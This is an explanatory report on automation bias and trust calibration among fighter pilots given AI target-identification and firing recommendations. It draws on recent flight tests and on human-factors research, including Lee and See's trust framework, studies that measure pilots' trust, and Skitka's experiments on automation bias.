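# Automation bias and trust calibration in pilots' use of AI recommendations in air combat

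## What an AI recommendation is in an air-to-air engagement

Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. In air combat, the cue may be a symbol on a fighter pilot's display that marks another aircraft as an enemy, or a prompt to fire at it. The pilot may shoot down an ally or an airliner by following a wrong cue, or lose to a real enemy by rejecting a correct one. Trust calibration is the attempt to match a pilot's trust in such a system to how often it is right. Researchers have long studied both problems in airline cockpits and air defence, where automated advice has been in use for longer. Fighters are a newer subject, so most of what follows about them relies on evidence from other settings.

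Modern air combat usually happens beyond visual range. At that distance, pilots tell friend from foe by sensors rather than eyesight, according to Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026). So even without AI, the pilot is looking at the output of software. An AI recommendation adds another layer to that output, and its effect depends a good deal on the stage of the engagement at which it comes.

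### From a radar echo to a shot

In a hypothetical encounter, a fighter's sensors are tracking an unidentified aircraft 40 nautical miles ahead. The two are closing at 1,200 knots, or 20 nautical miles a minute, so they will meet in two minutes. An AI model on board labels the other aircraft hostile, with a score of 0.85. The pilot must decide whether to fire, and probably has less than two minutes, since the other aircraft may carry missiles too. If those missiles are dangerous from 25 nautical miles, the pilot has 45 seconds.

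An engagement begins with detection. A radar sends out pulses and picks up their echoes, which give an object's direction and distance. The shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed of its approach. A passive receiver picks up signals that the other aircraft transmits, which gives a direction and a description of the signal but often no good distance. A contact can also arrive over a data link from another aircraft. At this point the pilot knows little more than that something is out there. AI can help separate weak signals from clutter, and its mistakes at this stage are missing real contacts or reporting false ones.

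Software then combines successive detections into a track, a contact with a position, a course and a speed. A closing speed of 1,200 knots could mean two fighters flying at 600 knots each, or a fighter at 720 knots meeting an airliner at 480. Once the track is steady, the computer can subtract the fighter's own motion to show the pilot which it is. AI can contribute at this stage through sensor fusion, the merging of reports from radar, receivers and data links into one track per aircraft. Fusion errors are hard to spot from the cockpit because the pilot still sees a normal symbol when the software merges two aircraft into one track or attaches one aircraft's identity to its neighbour.

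The next step is identification, and the first tool for it is identification friend or foe (IFF). The fighter transmits a coded electronic question, and a transponder on the other aircraft answers. Military versions encrypt the exchange so that an enemy cannot easily imitate a friend. A correct reply marks the aircraft as a friend and rules it out as a target. A missing reply is not enough to confirm an enemy, because an ally's transponder may have failed or hold the wrong codes, and an airliner carries no military codes.

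The pilot needs other evidence that an aircraft is hostile, such as the type of radar it is using, the features of its echo, where it came from, whether it is keeping to an airway, or a report from a controller with a better view. An AI classifier may combine several of these into a label and a score, such as the 0.85 in the 40-mile case. That score is a probability only if someone has checked that the model's scores match how often tracks turned out to be hostile. If they match, and today's conditions resemble those of the check, about 15 in every 100 tracks scored 0.85 will not be hostile.

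Sensors mostly reveal the type of aircraft or radar, which does not establish allegiance, since Russia and Ukraine both fly the Su-27. On the radio, US forces use "bandit" for an aircraft they have identified as an enemy and "hostile" for an enemy that the pilot is also cleared to fire on. If a model labels an aircraft "hostile" on the display, a pilot in a hurry could mistake the label for clearance to fire, when the model has only estimated the aircraft's identity.

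If there are several tracks, the pilot has to rank them by the danger they pose, based on their range, heading, speed and presumed weapons. AI can do this faster than a person. But the presumed weapons depend on the identification, so an identification error carries into the ranking. If the model mistakes a neutral aircraft for a fighter with long-range missiles, that aircraft goes to the top of the list and draws the pilot's attention.

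Before deciding to fire, the pilot needs to know whether a missile can reach the target, which the aircraft's computer works out, where friendly aircraft are, and whether the rules of engagement permit the shot. The rules of engagement set out what identification and authority a pilot needs before firing, and they differ from one campaign to the next. A permissive set might allow a shot at any track that does not answer IFF and has come out of enemy airspace. A stricter set might require two independent kinds of identification, a controller's declaration, or even visual identification. In the 40-mile case, the AI's label might tip the decision under permissive rules but count for very little under strict ones. Meeting the stricter rules also takes longer, and the aircraft close by more than three miles during a ten-second exchange with a controller.

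AI can be used in this last step to propose a shot or a manoeuvre. Such a proposal depends on all the earlier steps. "Fire now" presupposes that the contact is real, that the track is one aircraft, that the aircraft is an enemy and that it is the right one to deal with first. The pilot may see none of the reasoning behind these judgements.

### Advice, consent and veto

The damage a wrong recommendation can do depends partly on what happens if the pilot does nothing. If the system only gives advice, it displays its output and the pilot carries out every action. Human-factors researchers often call the other two arrangements management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the system prepares the whole action, for instance by choosing the target, the weapon and the moment of launch, and then waits for approval. Under management by exception, it announces what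 it is about to do and goes ahead unless the pilot stops it in time.

If the pilot in the 40-mile case is busy with a second aircraft and never looks at the first, no missile is launched under advice or consent. Under a veto arrangement, the system launches one based on the 0.85 figure. Consent protects against this kind of neglect, but less against hasty approval, because the pilot can approve with one press. A pilot acting on advice has to designate the target and select the weapon, and may notice in doing so that something is wrong. A veto still makes sense for some tasks, such as releasing decoy flares at an approaching missile, where a needless release does little harm and a late one may lead to the loss of the aircraft.

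### What has flown

Flight tests in 2025 and 2026 have used AI for several of these steps. Almost all public information about the tests comes from the companies that built the systems.

Project Overwatch used an AI model for identification. Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the F-35, announced in February that it had flown the model on that fighter from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The model ran within the aircraft's fusion system and resolved ambiguities among emitters (sources of radar or radio signals). The company says this was the first time a tactical AI model had generated an independent combat identification on a pilot's display in flight. Engineers then used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and reloaded it for the next flight.

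Defense News described a model that had suggested a combat target to the pilot, which is more than the announcement supports. Identifying an emitter does not make it a target, and the emitters may not have been aircraft. Trevithick (2026), in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*, took the test to be about the radars of ground-based air defences. The F-35 recognises a radar by comparing its signal with a stored library, and Trevithick recalls that the jet failed to identify an SA-20, a Russian surface-to-air missile system, during patrols on NATO's eastern flank after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Colonel Craig Andrle, then the head of the fighter wing, knew from intelligence that the SA-20 was there and thought that it might be operating in a mode held in reserve for war. That intelligence was better than the aircraft's own identification, but the pilot in the 40-mile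 case, facing a moving aircraft, may well have no second source.

A Lockheed Martin spokesperson told Trevithick that the pilot in the test saw identifications from both the old system and the new one, displayed in the same style. This lets the pilot check one against the other to some extent, but both systems presumably drew on the same receivers, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two separate sources. If they disagree, the pilot needs some reason to prefer one of them. Lockheed Martin claims that the model cut the time pilots take to decide, but its release contains no figures for the time saved or the model's accuracy, and no information on whether the pilot accepted a wrong identification.

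The quick retraining, which Lockheed Martin presents as a strength, may also make calibrated trust (trust that matches how often the system is right in the current conditions) harder to acquire, because what a pilot learned about the model on one sortie may not hold on the next. The training data may also be unreliable. Semafor notes that unfriendly states hide what their aircraft can do, and a 2025 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by Defense News, warns that some adversaries practise active deception. US Air Force doctrine of April 2025, also quoted by Defense News, states that AI "lacks context sensitivity and reasoning" and leaves military discretion with Air Force personnel.

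Fighter pilots normally take direction from air battle managers, who watch radar and intelligence feeds and tell several pilots at once where to fly. Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test* reports that in August 2025, during a joint US exercise, pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s took such direction by radio from Starsage, software made by the American company Raft AI. Starsage compared the pilots' check-ins with the day's tasking order and announced that enough aircraft were airborne for the mission. When the pilots later asked for a threat assessment, it gave a "picture call", a summary of the enemy's formations, and reported a single group of five aircraft. A human battle manager monitored each scenario, and the pilots could ask for human direction.

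The sensor feed behind that picture was simulated. The exercise is evidence that pilots and software can hold such a conversation in flight, but very little evidence that the picture would be accurate with real radars and an enemy trying to deceive them. Raft's chief executive, Shubhi Mishra, claims that decisions which once took minutes now take seconds. Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025) remarks that the same speed could remove strategic judgement from the process. In an earlier trial, reported by ExecutiveBiz, human operators found the system's communication nearly flawless despite degraded audio, but it could have earned the same rating while describing the picture wrongly. The picture call, as Fox News describes it, also included no measure of confidence, so a pilot in the 40-mile case would have been told about the enemy but not about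 the 0.85.

Centaur went furthest along the sequence. The German company Helsing built it and trained it by reinforcement learning through self-play, in which a program improves by fighting simulated battles against versions of itself. The Swedish manufacturer Saab installed it in a Gripen E fighter. Helsing (2025) reports that the pilot switched Centaur on during flights over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025, and that it then flew the aircraft through beyond-visual-range combat manoeuvres and gave the pilot commands to fire. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. Saab (2025) also describes the agent as manoeuvring on its own and cueing the pilot to fire.

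Centaur therefore worked under two of the arrangements at once. Its manoeuvring was close to action unless vetoed, while the pilot decided whether to shoot. The two are linked, because the agent has already chosen the geometry of the fight by the time the firing cue appears, and a pilot who refuses the cue has to take over in a position the agent flew into. These flights could have tested whether pilots accept more cues for that reason, but neither company has reported on it.

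The conditions were also easier than in the 40-mile case. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) gives the fullest account. On the third flight, the opponent was a crewed Gripen D, the weapons were simulated, and an airborne radar aircraft gave both sides additional targeting data. The team varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some runs switched off the outside command data to test how the agent performed without it. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* differs on the first two flights, reporting that they went through a simulator. In both accounts, the Gripen D was the enemy by prior arrangement, so nobody had to work out whether it was hostile, and neither account mentions neutral traffic that Centaur or the pilot could have mistaken for it.

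Helsing says Centaur already has "human-level capabilities" in complex missions, and Saab's test pilot Marcus Wandt told reporters that a human could no longer be sure of beating an AI-supported opponent. Neither company published a win-loss record with these statements. The press coverage relied on what the companies chose to disclose. Jennings, for example, based *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI* on a briefing by the joint project team.

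The accounts of Overwatch, Starsage and Centaur have the same gap. Journalists added details and some doubts, but none had results from an outside evaluator, and no account includes a count of how often pilots followed wrong recommendations or refused right ones. The flights establish that AI recommendations can reach a fighter pilot in the air, but evidence of what pilots then do with them has to come from elsewhere.

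### What the European programmes intend for the pilot

Two multinational programmes set out to build the next generation of European fighters around a pilot who works with AI and uncrewed aircraft. One was the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a project of France, Germany and Spain. According to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*, it was to combine a new fighter with drones and a "combat cloud", a network that would connect them with other forces. France and Germany dropped the joint fighter in June 2026. Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026) reports that France will build its own aircraft, aiming for conventional missions from 2040, and that the head of its air force wants to keep working with Germany on the combat cloud. Germany expects to choose a new course in the first quarter of 2027, and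 one option is to join the rival British, Italian and Japanese project.

That project, the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), is still going ahead after months of delay over British funding. In July 2026 the partners signed an 18-month contract worth £4.6 billion, and they plan to have the aircraft in service from 2035 (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures 'major step forward' for GCAP fighter jet*). Airforce Technology's *Edgewing opens Turin hub for GCAP fighter programme* describes plans for AI support for the pilot and the ability to direct uncrewed systems. The British defence minister Maria Eagle expects pilots to "still have a crucial role to play" when the aircraft arrives (UK Defence Journal, *Britain highlights role of AI in next generation fighter jet*). One official quoted by FlightGlobal pictures the crewed aircraft as a "quarterback" among drones and can imagine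 a later formation of three uncrewed fighters and one crewed.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force Advances Human-Machine Teaming With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2025) describes an F-16C pilot and an F-15E pilot who each controlled two XQ-58A drones in air combat training. A pilot in this role would have to judge recommendations based on data from other aircraft's sensors as well as their own. The British, Italian and Japanese statements do not specify whether a shot would need the pilot's consent or could go ahead unless the pilot vetoed it. Each of the three countries will also choose its own uncrewed aircraft, according to UA.News' *Britain, Italy and Japan confirm participation in new fighter programme*, so pilots of the same fighter may work with different machines.

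## Calibrated trust and how it is measured

A pilot who flies with an AI in the cockpit and drones of several makes has to decide how much to trust each one. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews decades of research on such decisions, covering trust in people as well as machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and failure would hurt them. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output.

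Whether a pilot relies on a system depends on more than trust. A pilot may know that the classifier did well in the last exercise (a belief), feel confident in it (trust) and plan to use its labels (an intention), but still hold fire on a target labelled "hostile" because a controller has just called on the radio. Another pilot may doubt the label but act on it because there is no time to check. Lee and See list workload, self-confidence and the effort of engaging a system among the factors that can make people rely on it more or less than they trust it. A researcher who sees a pilot act on a recommendation therefore learns more about the pilot's reliance than about their trust.

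### Matching trust to capability

Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. When trust exceeds capability, people misuse the system. Lee and See give the example of Airbus A320 pilots who trusted the autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed the aircraft. When trust falls short of capability, people reject useful automation, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

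Good calibration on average can hide large errors. Suppose a classifier identifies 95 in 100 tracks correctly in clear conditions and 60 in 100 when an enemy is jamming the radar, and a pilot meets the two conditions equally often. A pilot who always expects it to be right 78 times in 100 is almost exactly right on average, but underestimates its accuracy by 17 points in clear conditions and overestimates it by 18 under jamming. This pilot's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely trust follows changes in capability. A pilot whose expectation drops from 80 to 75 when the jamming starts still has poor resolution, because the classifier's accuracy has fallen by 35 points.

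They also ask how specific trust is. Functional specificity means that a person trusts each part of a system according to that part's ability. The pilot of the Gripen that Centaur flew could feel and see how well Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft, and might therefore also trust its commands to fire, which depend on other judgements. Temporal specificity means that trust changes when capability does. A pilot who learns about the jamming at the debriefing will adjust their trust too late for that sortie.

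Lee and See describe three kinds of information that can support trust: performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust based on several of these tends to be sturdier than trust based on one. For example, engineers may retrain a model between flights, as Lockheed Martin's did on the F-35. Someone who knew only roughly how often the old version was right then has little basis for judging the new one, but someone who knows which emitters the engineers added, and from what recordings, can at least guess where it will be weak.

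### The four outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and the pilot can follow it or reject it. For a system that labels a track hostile and proposes a shot, the combinations are these:

| | Pilot follows | Pilot rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | The pilot fires at an enemy | An enemy escapes, or fires first |
| **Advice is wrong** | The pilot fires at a friend or a neutral aircraft | The pilot spares an aircraft that the system had mislabelled |

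If the system wrongly labels an enemy "neutral", a pilot who follows that advice leaves the enemy free to attack. Following wrong advice is not always a commission error, because there may have been no contrary evidence for the pilot to find.

A pilot's trust is calibrated when they expect the advice to be right about as often as it is. Following the advice at that same rate can lead to more mistakes than always following it. Suppose 85 of 100 recommendations are right and the pilot cannot tell which. Following all of them gives 85 correct decisions, while following 85 at random gives about 74 (72 correct acceptances and 2 correct refusals). Whether to follow a recommendation depends on the pilot's expectation and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

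### How good the advice has to be

Let p be the probability that the track is hostile, after the pilot has taken everything into account. Let C_wrong be the cost of firing at an aircraft that is not hostile, and C_miss the cost of holding fire on one that is. Correct decisions cost nothing. Then:

- expected cost of firing = (1 − p) × C_wrong
- expected cost of holding fire = p × C_miss

Firing is the better choice when (1 − p) × C_wrong is less than p × C_miss. Adding p × C_wrong to both sides leaves C_wrong < p × (C_wrong + C_miss), and so the pilot should fire only if

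p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss).

In the 40-mile case the AI scored the track at 0.85. If the score is a true probability, the pilot has no other evidence, and a wrong shot is nine times as harmful as failing to fire at an enemy, the threshold for firing is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.90, so 0.85 is too low. Over 100 such encounters, always firing would mean 15 wrong shots and a total harm of 135 (15 × 9), while never firing would mean 85 missed enemies and a total harm of 85 (85 × 1).

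The pilot who holds fire here is making a good decision, even though the rejected advice is right 85 times in 100. An observer who counted refusals would probably record this as under-trust, but the pilot may trust the label exactly as much as its accuracy warrants and still consider it too unreliable to justify shooting.

Reaching the threshold would take little more evidence. A probability of 0.85 that the aircraft is hostile gives odds of about 5.7 to 1, and the threshold requires 9 to 1. One more piece of independent evidence would close the gap if it were about 1.6 times as likely to appear when the aircraft is hostile as when it is not. A second reading of the same radar return would add little, but a report from a controller with a different radar might well be enough.

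The stakes also change as the aircraft close. At 40 miles the pilot loses little by waiting and can look for that evidence. Near 25 miles, where the enemy's missiles become dangerous in this example, missing the chance to shoot may mean losing the pilot's own aircraft. If C_miss doubles while C_wrong stays the same, the threshold falls to 9/11, or about 0.82, and the same 0.85 now justifies a shot even without new information about the target. This result is uncomfortable, but it follows from the higher C_miss and is a reason to spend the early seconds checking.

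All of this uses p, the pilot's own probability, which may differ from the AI's score. Even a checked score can mislead if hostile aircraft are rarer today than in the test data. Calibrated trust lets a pilot turn a displayed score of 0.85 into a sensible p.

Military lawyers and pilots could fairly object that nobody fires on this basis. Commanders set the rules of engagement with law and politics in mind, and no pilot has the authority to decide that one friendly aircraft is worth nine escaped enemies, a figure that is itself invented. Under strict rules, a pilot may be barred from firing even on a track scored 0.99 until a controller declares it hostile.

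Whoever writes the rules for attacking a target has to weigh wrong attacks against missed ones, even if the rules contain no numbers. A rule that requires two independent identifications lets more enemies go than a rule that requires one, so it makes sense only if wrong attacks are much worse than missed ones. Engineers make a similar choice when they set the score at which a display recommends an attack. In an F-16 simulator study, *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) had participants treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. If that score were a true probability, the cut-off would imply that a wrong attack is four times as bad as a missed one. This may be reasonable for their missions, where the false targets were decoys, but it would be hard to defend near an airway, where a false target could be a civilian aircraft.

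The formula is therefore most useful on the ground, to people who write rules and design displays. It is less useful to a pilot in the air, who can treat it as a reason to hold fire when the rules permit a shot, but never as a reason to fire against the rules.

### Why measures of trust disagree

Trust is an attitude that researchers cannot observe directly, so they infer it from what people report or do. The simplest tool is a questionnaire after the flight. Scielzo and Lin's participants, half of them military pilots, rated their simulated drones on items such as dependability and predictability after each mission. One score for a whole mission cannot show when trust rose or fell, and people give it after they know how the mission turned out.

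Questionnaires about automation in general may be even worse at predicting how someone will behave with a given system. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%, the opposite of what the scale's name suggests. One explanation they offer is that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust, though they say this needs further study.

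Ratings during the mission can record changes in trust as they happen. The F-16 simulator had a five-point trust scale on a tablet in the cockpit, which blinked if the participant had not used it for 45 seconds. Answering takes attention from the task, and being asked so often about their trust in a machine may make participants warier of it. In an earlier experiment with drones in a simulated search and rescue, Hartzler and colleagues (2023) found that participants more often behaved in ways that suggested high trust when they rated their trust as high.

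Compliance rates measure how often people do what the system recommends. This behavior is what matters in combat, but people comply for many reasons. A pilot who had already identified the track from other evidence will agree with a correct label without relying on it. To separate reliance from agreement, an experimenter needs either some wrong recommendations or a record of what the pilot would have decided alone.

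In the F-16 study, participants' trust ratings during the mission did not correlate significantly with how often they complied with recommendations. Trust scores from a questionnaire after the mission had a correlation of 0.48 with compliance, which accounts for a little under a quarter of the variation. By then, participants had received reports on whether their attacks had hit real targets. Accurate recommendations could have raised both compliance and the later scores, so this correlation does not establish that trust made people comply.

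Gaze is the least intrusive measure of trust. Researchers use a camera to track how often the pilot looks at the automation's displays or checks its behaviour. Frequent checks may signal distrust, but a careful pilot with time to spare may also check often. A pilot who hardly looks may trust the system or may be overwhelmed by something else.

Pilots' behaviour can easily mislead observers about how much they trust an autonomous system. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examines about 200 hours of tests in Canada of a small two-seat aircraft with an autonomous pilot. The paper treats a takeover as the moment when trust drops below a threshold that changes with risk and workload. During take-off, the test pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disconnects the autonomy. According to the paper, the pilot had not seen the autonomy do anything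 wrong, but the threshold had risen because a mistake close to the ground would leave little room for recovery.

The pilot sometimes took over on the taxiway because the system drove too gently and slowly, even though everyone thought the risk there was very low. Counting takeovers would therefore misclassify impatience as distrust. In flights that required the aircraft to rock and pitch in a set pattern, the pilots accepted larger motions when they flew themselves than when the system did, although they knew that it had finer control. Their willingness to rely on the system did not match their belief about its ability, much as Lee and See's scheme allows. The trust curves behind this analysis are weak evidence, since two pilots and three engineers drew them up afterwards from recordings of flights that were not designed to study trust. A camera did at least record the pilot's hand on the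 switch at the time.

Trust measures give different results partly because they measure different things. A questionnaire records a pilot's attitude to the whole system over a whole flight, while a takeover is a single act that also depends on the risk and workload at that moment.

### Nine pilots in a dogfight

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) wanted measures of trust that would work in a fighter. Its Air Combat Evolution programme aimed to test how well pilots and AI trust each other in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, according to Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019). The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, which joined the work, wanted to learn whether pilots were trusting the AI or taking the controls from it, according to Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs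 DARPA on AI in aerial combat*.

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, ran an experiment with nine evaluation pilots and nine live-flight scenarios. An autonomous agent controlled the pilot's aircraft in a dogfight. The pilot supervised the agent while working on a separate task as mission manager, which is roughly the division of labour that air forces expect in future cockpits. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, estimated their mental workload during flight and recorded how well they did the management task.

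Highland and colleagues identified three possible signs of trust: whether the pilot disengaged the autonomy, a "cross-check ratio" indicating how much the pilot was checking on the agent, and mental workload. They report that conventional subjective measures of trust supported all three, and that this was the first time anyone had measured objective indicators of trust in real time in such flights.

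That result is useful but limited. If researchers check gaze and workload measures against questionnaires, the new measures may be faster, but they can be no better than the questionnaires as evidence of trust. Workload is the most doubtful of the three because the fight itself changes it. A hard turn with an opponent close behind could raise a pilot's workload whatever the pilot thinks of the AI. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) examines how workload responds to different phases of air combat manoeuvring while an autonomous pilot flies.

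Highland and colleagues leave it to future work to classify the trust they measured as appropriate trust, overtrust or under-trust. That requires comparing the pilot's trust with how good the agent was at each moment, because a pilot who never disengages the agent may be complacent or may have an excellent agent.

It is also unclear what the pilots were trusting. *Automating Flight Control*, an article on DARPA's trials, describes the AI in the laboratory's L-29 jets as generating control inputs that a safety pilot then carried out. A companion study, *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (2024), used a similar arrangement. Six students of the US Air Force Test Pilot School judged an "agent-directed human pilot" in dogfights, and their ratings of how appropriate its behaviour was varied with the difficulty of the opponent. Having a person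 carry out the AI's inputs is a sensible precaution, but a passenger who knows about it may relax because of that person rather than the AI.

The larger difference in the 40-mile case is how long the pilot waits for evidence about the AI. In a dogfight, the pilot can see the opponent and feel each manoeuvre, and so can judge the agent within seconds. A pilot who accepts a "hostile" label at 40 miles may not learn whether it was correct until after the missile has hit, and may never learn. The Iowa group's methods could be used for the 40-mile case, with the eye tracker recording whether the pilot opened the sensor data before accepting a label, but its findings about trust in an agent's flying apply much less. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner*, describes further L-29 flights in California for a project on trust in autonomy, but gives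 no results. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) explores ways to steer a pilot's attention between the autonomy and other tasks.

### One faulty drone among four

Researchers have tested Lee and See's functional specificity more directly with fighter pilots. In 2009, Keller and Rice had found that errors by unreliable parts of a system lowered people's trust in its reliable parts, an effect later researchers call contagion or pull-down. If the effect holds for pilots, one erratic drone could lead them to neglect three reliable ones.

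*Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, a paper by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and four colleagues in the Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making, reports a simulator study of thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired. Dolan (2024) describes the study in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Each pilot flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator while monitoring four drones. All four drones worked properly in two scenarios, and one was faulty in each of the other four. Each pilot therefore saw four faulty drones, twelve working drones flying beside them, and eight more working drones in the fault-free scenarios.

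Mator and Piper describe the procedure in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a set of slides from the data collection period. A faulty drone lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the error, after which an air battle manager announced it over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one drone to strike a ground target, then rated trust and workload on seven-point scales. Some scenarios used two types of drone, "SNAKE" and "LION", in case a visible difference helped pilots judge them separately.

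The faulty drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others, but it brought a higher workload than the reliable ones. The two types made no detectable difference. This surprised Lyons, though he told Dolan that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the type. He also stressed the small sample and the need for replication.

The result is encouraging for the idea of a pilot with several drones, but it is weaker evidence that contagion does not happen, because a study of thirteen pilots could easily miss a modest drop in trust. The choice of drone for the strike would not reveal such a drop either, since a pilot who trusted all four drones a little less after the fault would still choose the best one. Only the ratings could show the change.

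It was also easy to tell which drone was at fault. Pilots know what a drone out of position looks like, and they were told if they missed it. A wrong identification gives no such sign. A pilot who later learns that one "hostile" was an airliner may not know whether the cause was one drone's sensor, the fusion of several sensors or the classifier.

Another problem with treating separate trust in each drone as the ideal is that drones can share software. If four drones carry the same recognition model, a mistake by one is evidence about the other three, and a pilot would be wrong to keep trusting them as before. A bent antenna is a reason to doubt only the drone that has it, but a model that misreads a certain radar is a reason to doubt every label it gives that radar on any aircraft, though perhaps not to trust the drones' flying any less. To tell these cases apart in the air, the pilot would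 need to know which drones share software, and a name such as SNAKE or LION would help only if it indicated this.

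## Automation bias in following and monitoring automated advice

A pilot may know which of a system's labels to doubt and still fire on a wrong one because they never looked at the evidence against it. In *Automation Bias*, their 1998 study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues define automation bias by the errors that result from relying on automation instead of checking the evidence.

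*Automation*, Skitka's final report on a research project for NASA, describes two kinds of error. A commission error is following an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. In the 40-mile case, the pilot would make a commission error by firing on the "hostile" label while another page of the display shows a civil transponder code, and an omission error by overlooking a second fighter on the radar page because the AI has not flagged it.

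The definition of automation bias concerns how people reach a decision. A pilot who never checks the automated label takes the same shortcut whether the label is right or wrong, but an experimenter can count an error only when it is wrong.

Other writers use looser terms. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy paper from Georgetown University, treats the bias as over-reliance on a system, even when other information contradicts it. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley had called over-reliance "misuse" and counted monitoring failures and biased decisions among its results. Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it encourages people to turn to training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes of such errors.

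### A label that is right 99 times in 100

Suppose 99 in 100 of a system's "hostile" labels are right, and a pilot fires on a target that the system has wrongly labeled hostile. Whether the pilot showed automation bias depends on what else the pilot could have known.

If no information the pilot could have checked contradicted the label, the pilot relied reasonably on a good system and was unlucky. A probability of 0.99 is well above the 0.90 threshold in the earlier example, and a pilot who rejected every such label would, on average, let 99 enemies go for each wrong shot avoided.

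Suppose the pilot could have checked the civil transponder code by pressing one button but did not. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) calls this weak automation bias, which means relying on a system's cue, or on the absence of one, without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it. The paper compares it to complacency and associates it with negligence. In strong automation bias, the user knows about the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway.

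Failing to check a label is a fault only if the check is worth the time. Suppose 1% of "enemy" labels are wrong and a wrong shot is nine times as harmful as a missed enemy. If a missed enemy counts as one unit of harm, firing on every label causes an average of 0.09 units per encounter (0.01 × 9). A five-second check that exposed 80% of the wrong labels and never rejected a correct one would prevent 0.072 units. The delay would outweigh that benefit only if it let more than about 7 in 100 enemies escape or fire first (0.072 / 0.99), which is unlikely at 40 miles but possible at 25.

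A pilot who sees contrary evidence and fires anyway is not always biased either. A label that is right 99 times in 100 gives odds of 99 to 1, and the example's threshold for firing is 9 to 1. Contrary evidence should therefore stop the shot only if it is at least 11 times as likely to appear when the label is wrong as when it is right. A slightly odd altitude would hardly meet that standard, but a civil transponder code probably would, even though an enemy can transmit one. To establish strong bias, an investigator has to find out how the pilot interpreted the evidence, which is much harder than showing that it was on the screen.

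The pilot may also have examined the evidence but started from the label and adjusted too little. This is anchoring, and a controller's first guess could have the same effect as a machine's. Complacency is checking a system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. It is a habit that spans many labels, and a pilot can be complacent for months without making an error. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on both, reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Researchers disagree on whether complacency and automation bias are separate, and some reviewers use the terms interchangeably.

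The figure of 99 in 100 can be misleading. A classifier might correctly identify 99% of hostile aircraft and 99% of all others in a region where 1 track in 50 is hostile. Among 5,000 tracks, it would correctly label 99 of the 100 hostile ones and wrongly label 49 of the other 4,900 as hostile. Only 99 of its 148 "hostile" labels, or 67%, would then be right. A briefing that described the system as "99% accurate" would be at fault for leading a pilot to follow it far too readily.

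### Pilots and students with an imperfect aid

Mosier and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" airliners, in which screens have replaced most of the dials, on simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. One event was a false engine-fire warning that the other engine indications did not support, and pilots tended to shut the engine down anyway. When they later explained their decisions, pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present.

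After a wrong shot in air combat, a pilot might similarly report, in good faith, a second indication that never existed. Investigators would need a recording of the displays to discover the error. Such false memories also make it hard to tell from interviews whether a pilot checked anything.

The airline study did not establish whether people would have missed the same events without automation. Skitka's team tested this with 80 students in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. There were 100 events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. The aid missed six events and recommended the wrong response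 to another six. The team told the aided students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

On the six events that the aid missed, aided students failed to respond to 2.44 on average, and unaided students to 0.18. On the six wrong directives, aided students followed 3.92. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. The average scores, partly calculated from Skitka's figures, look like this:

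| Correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

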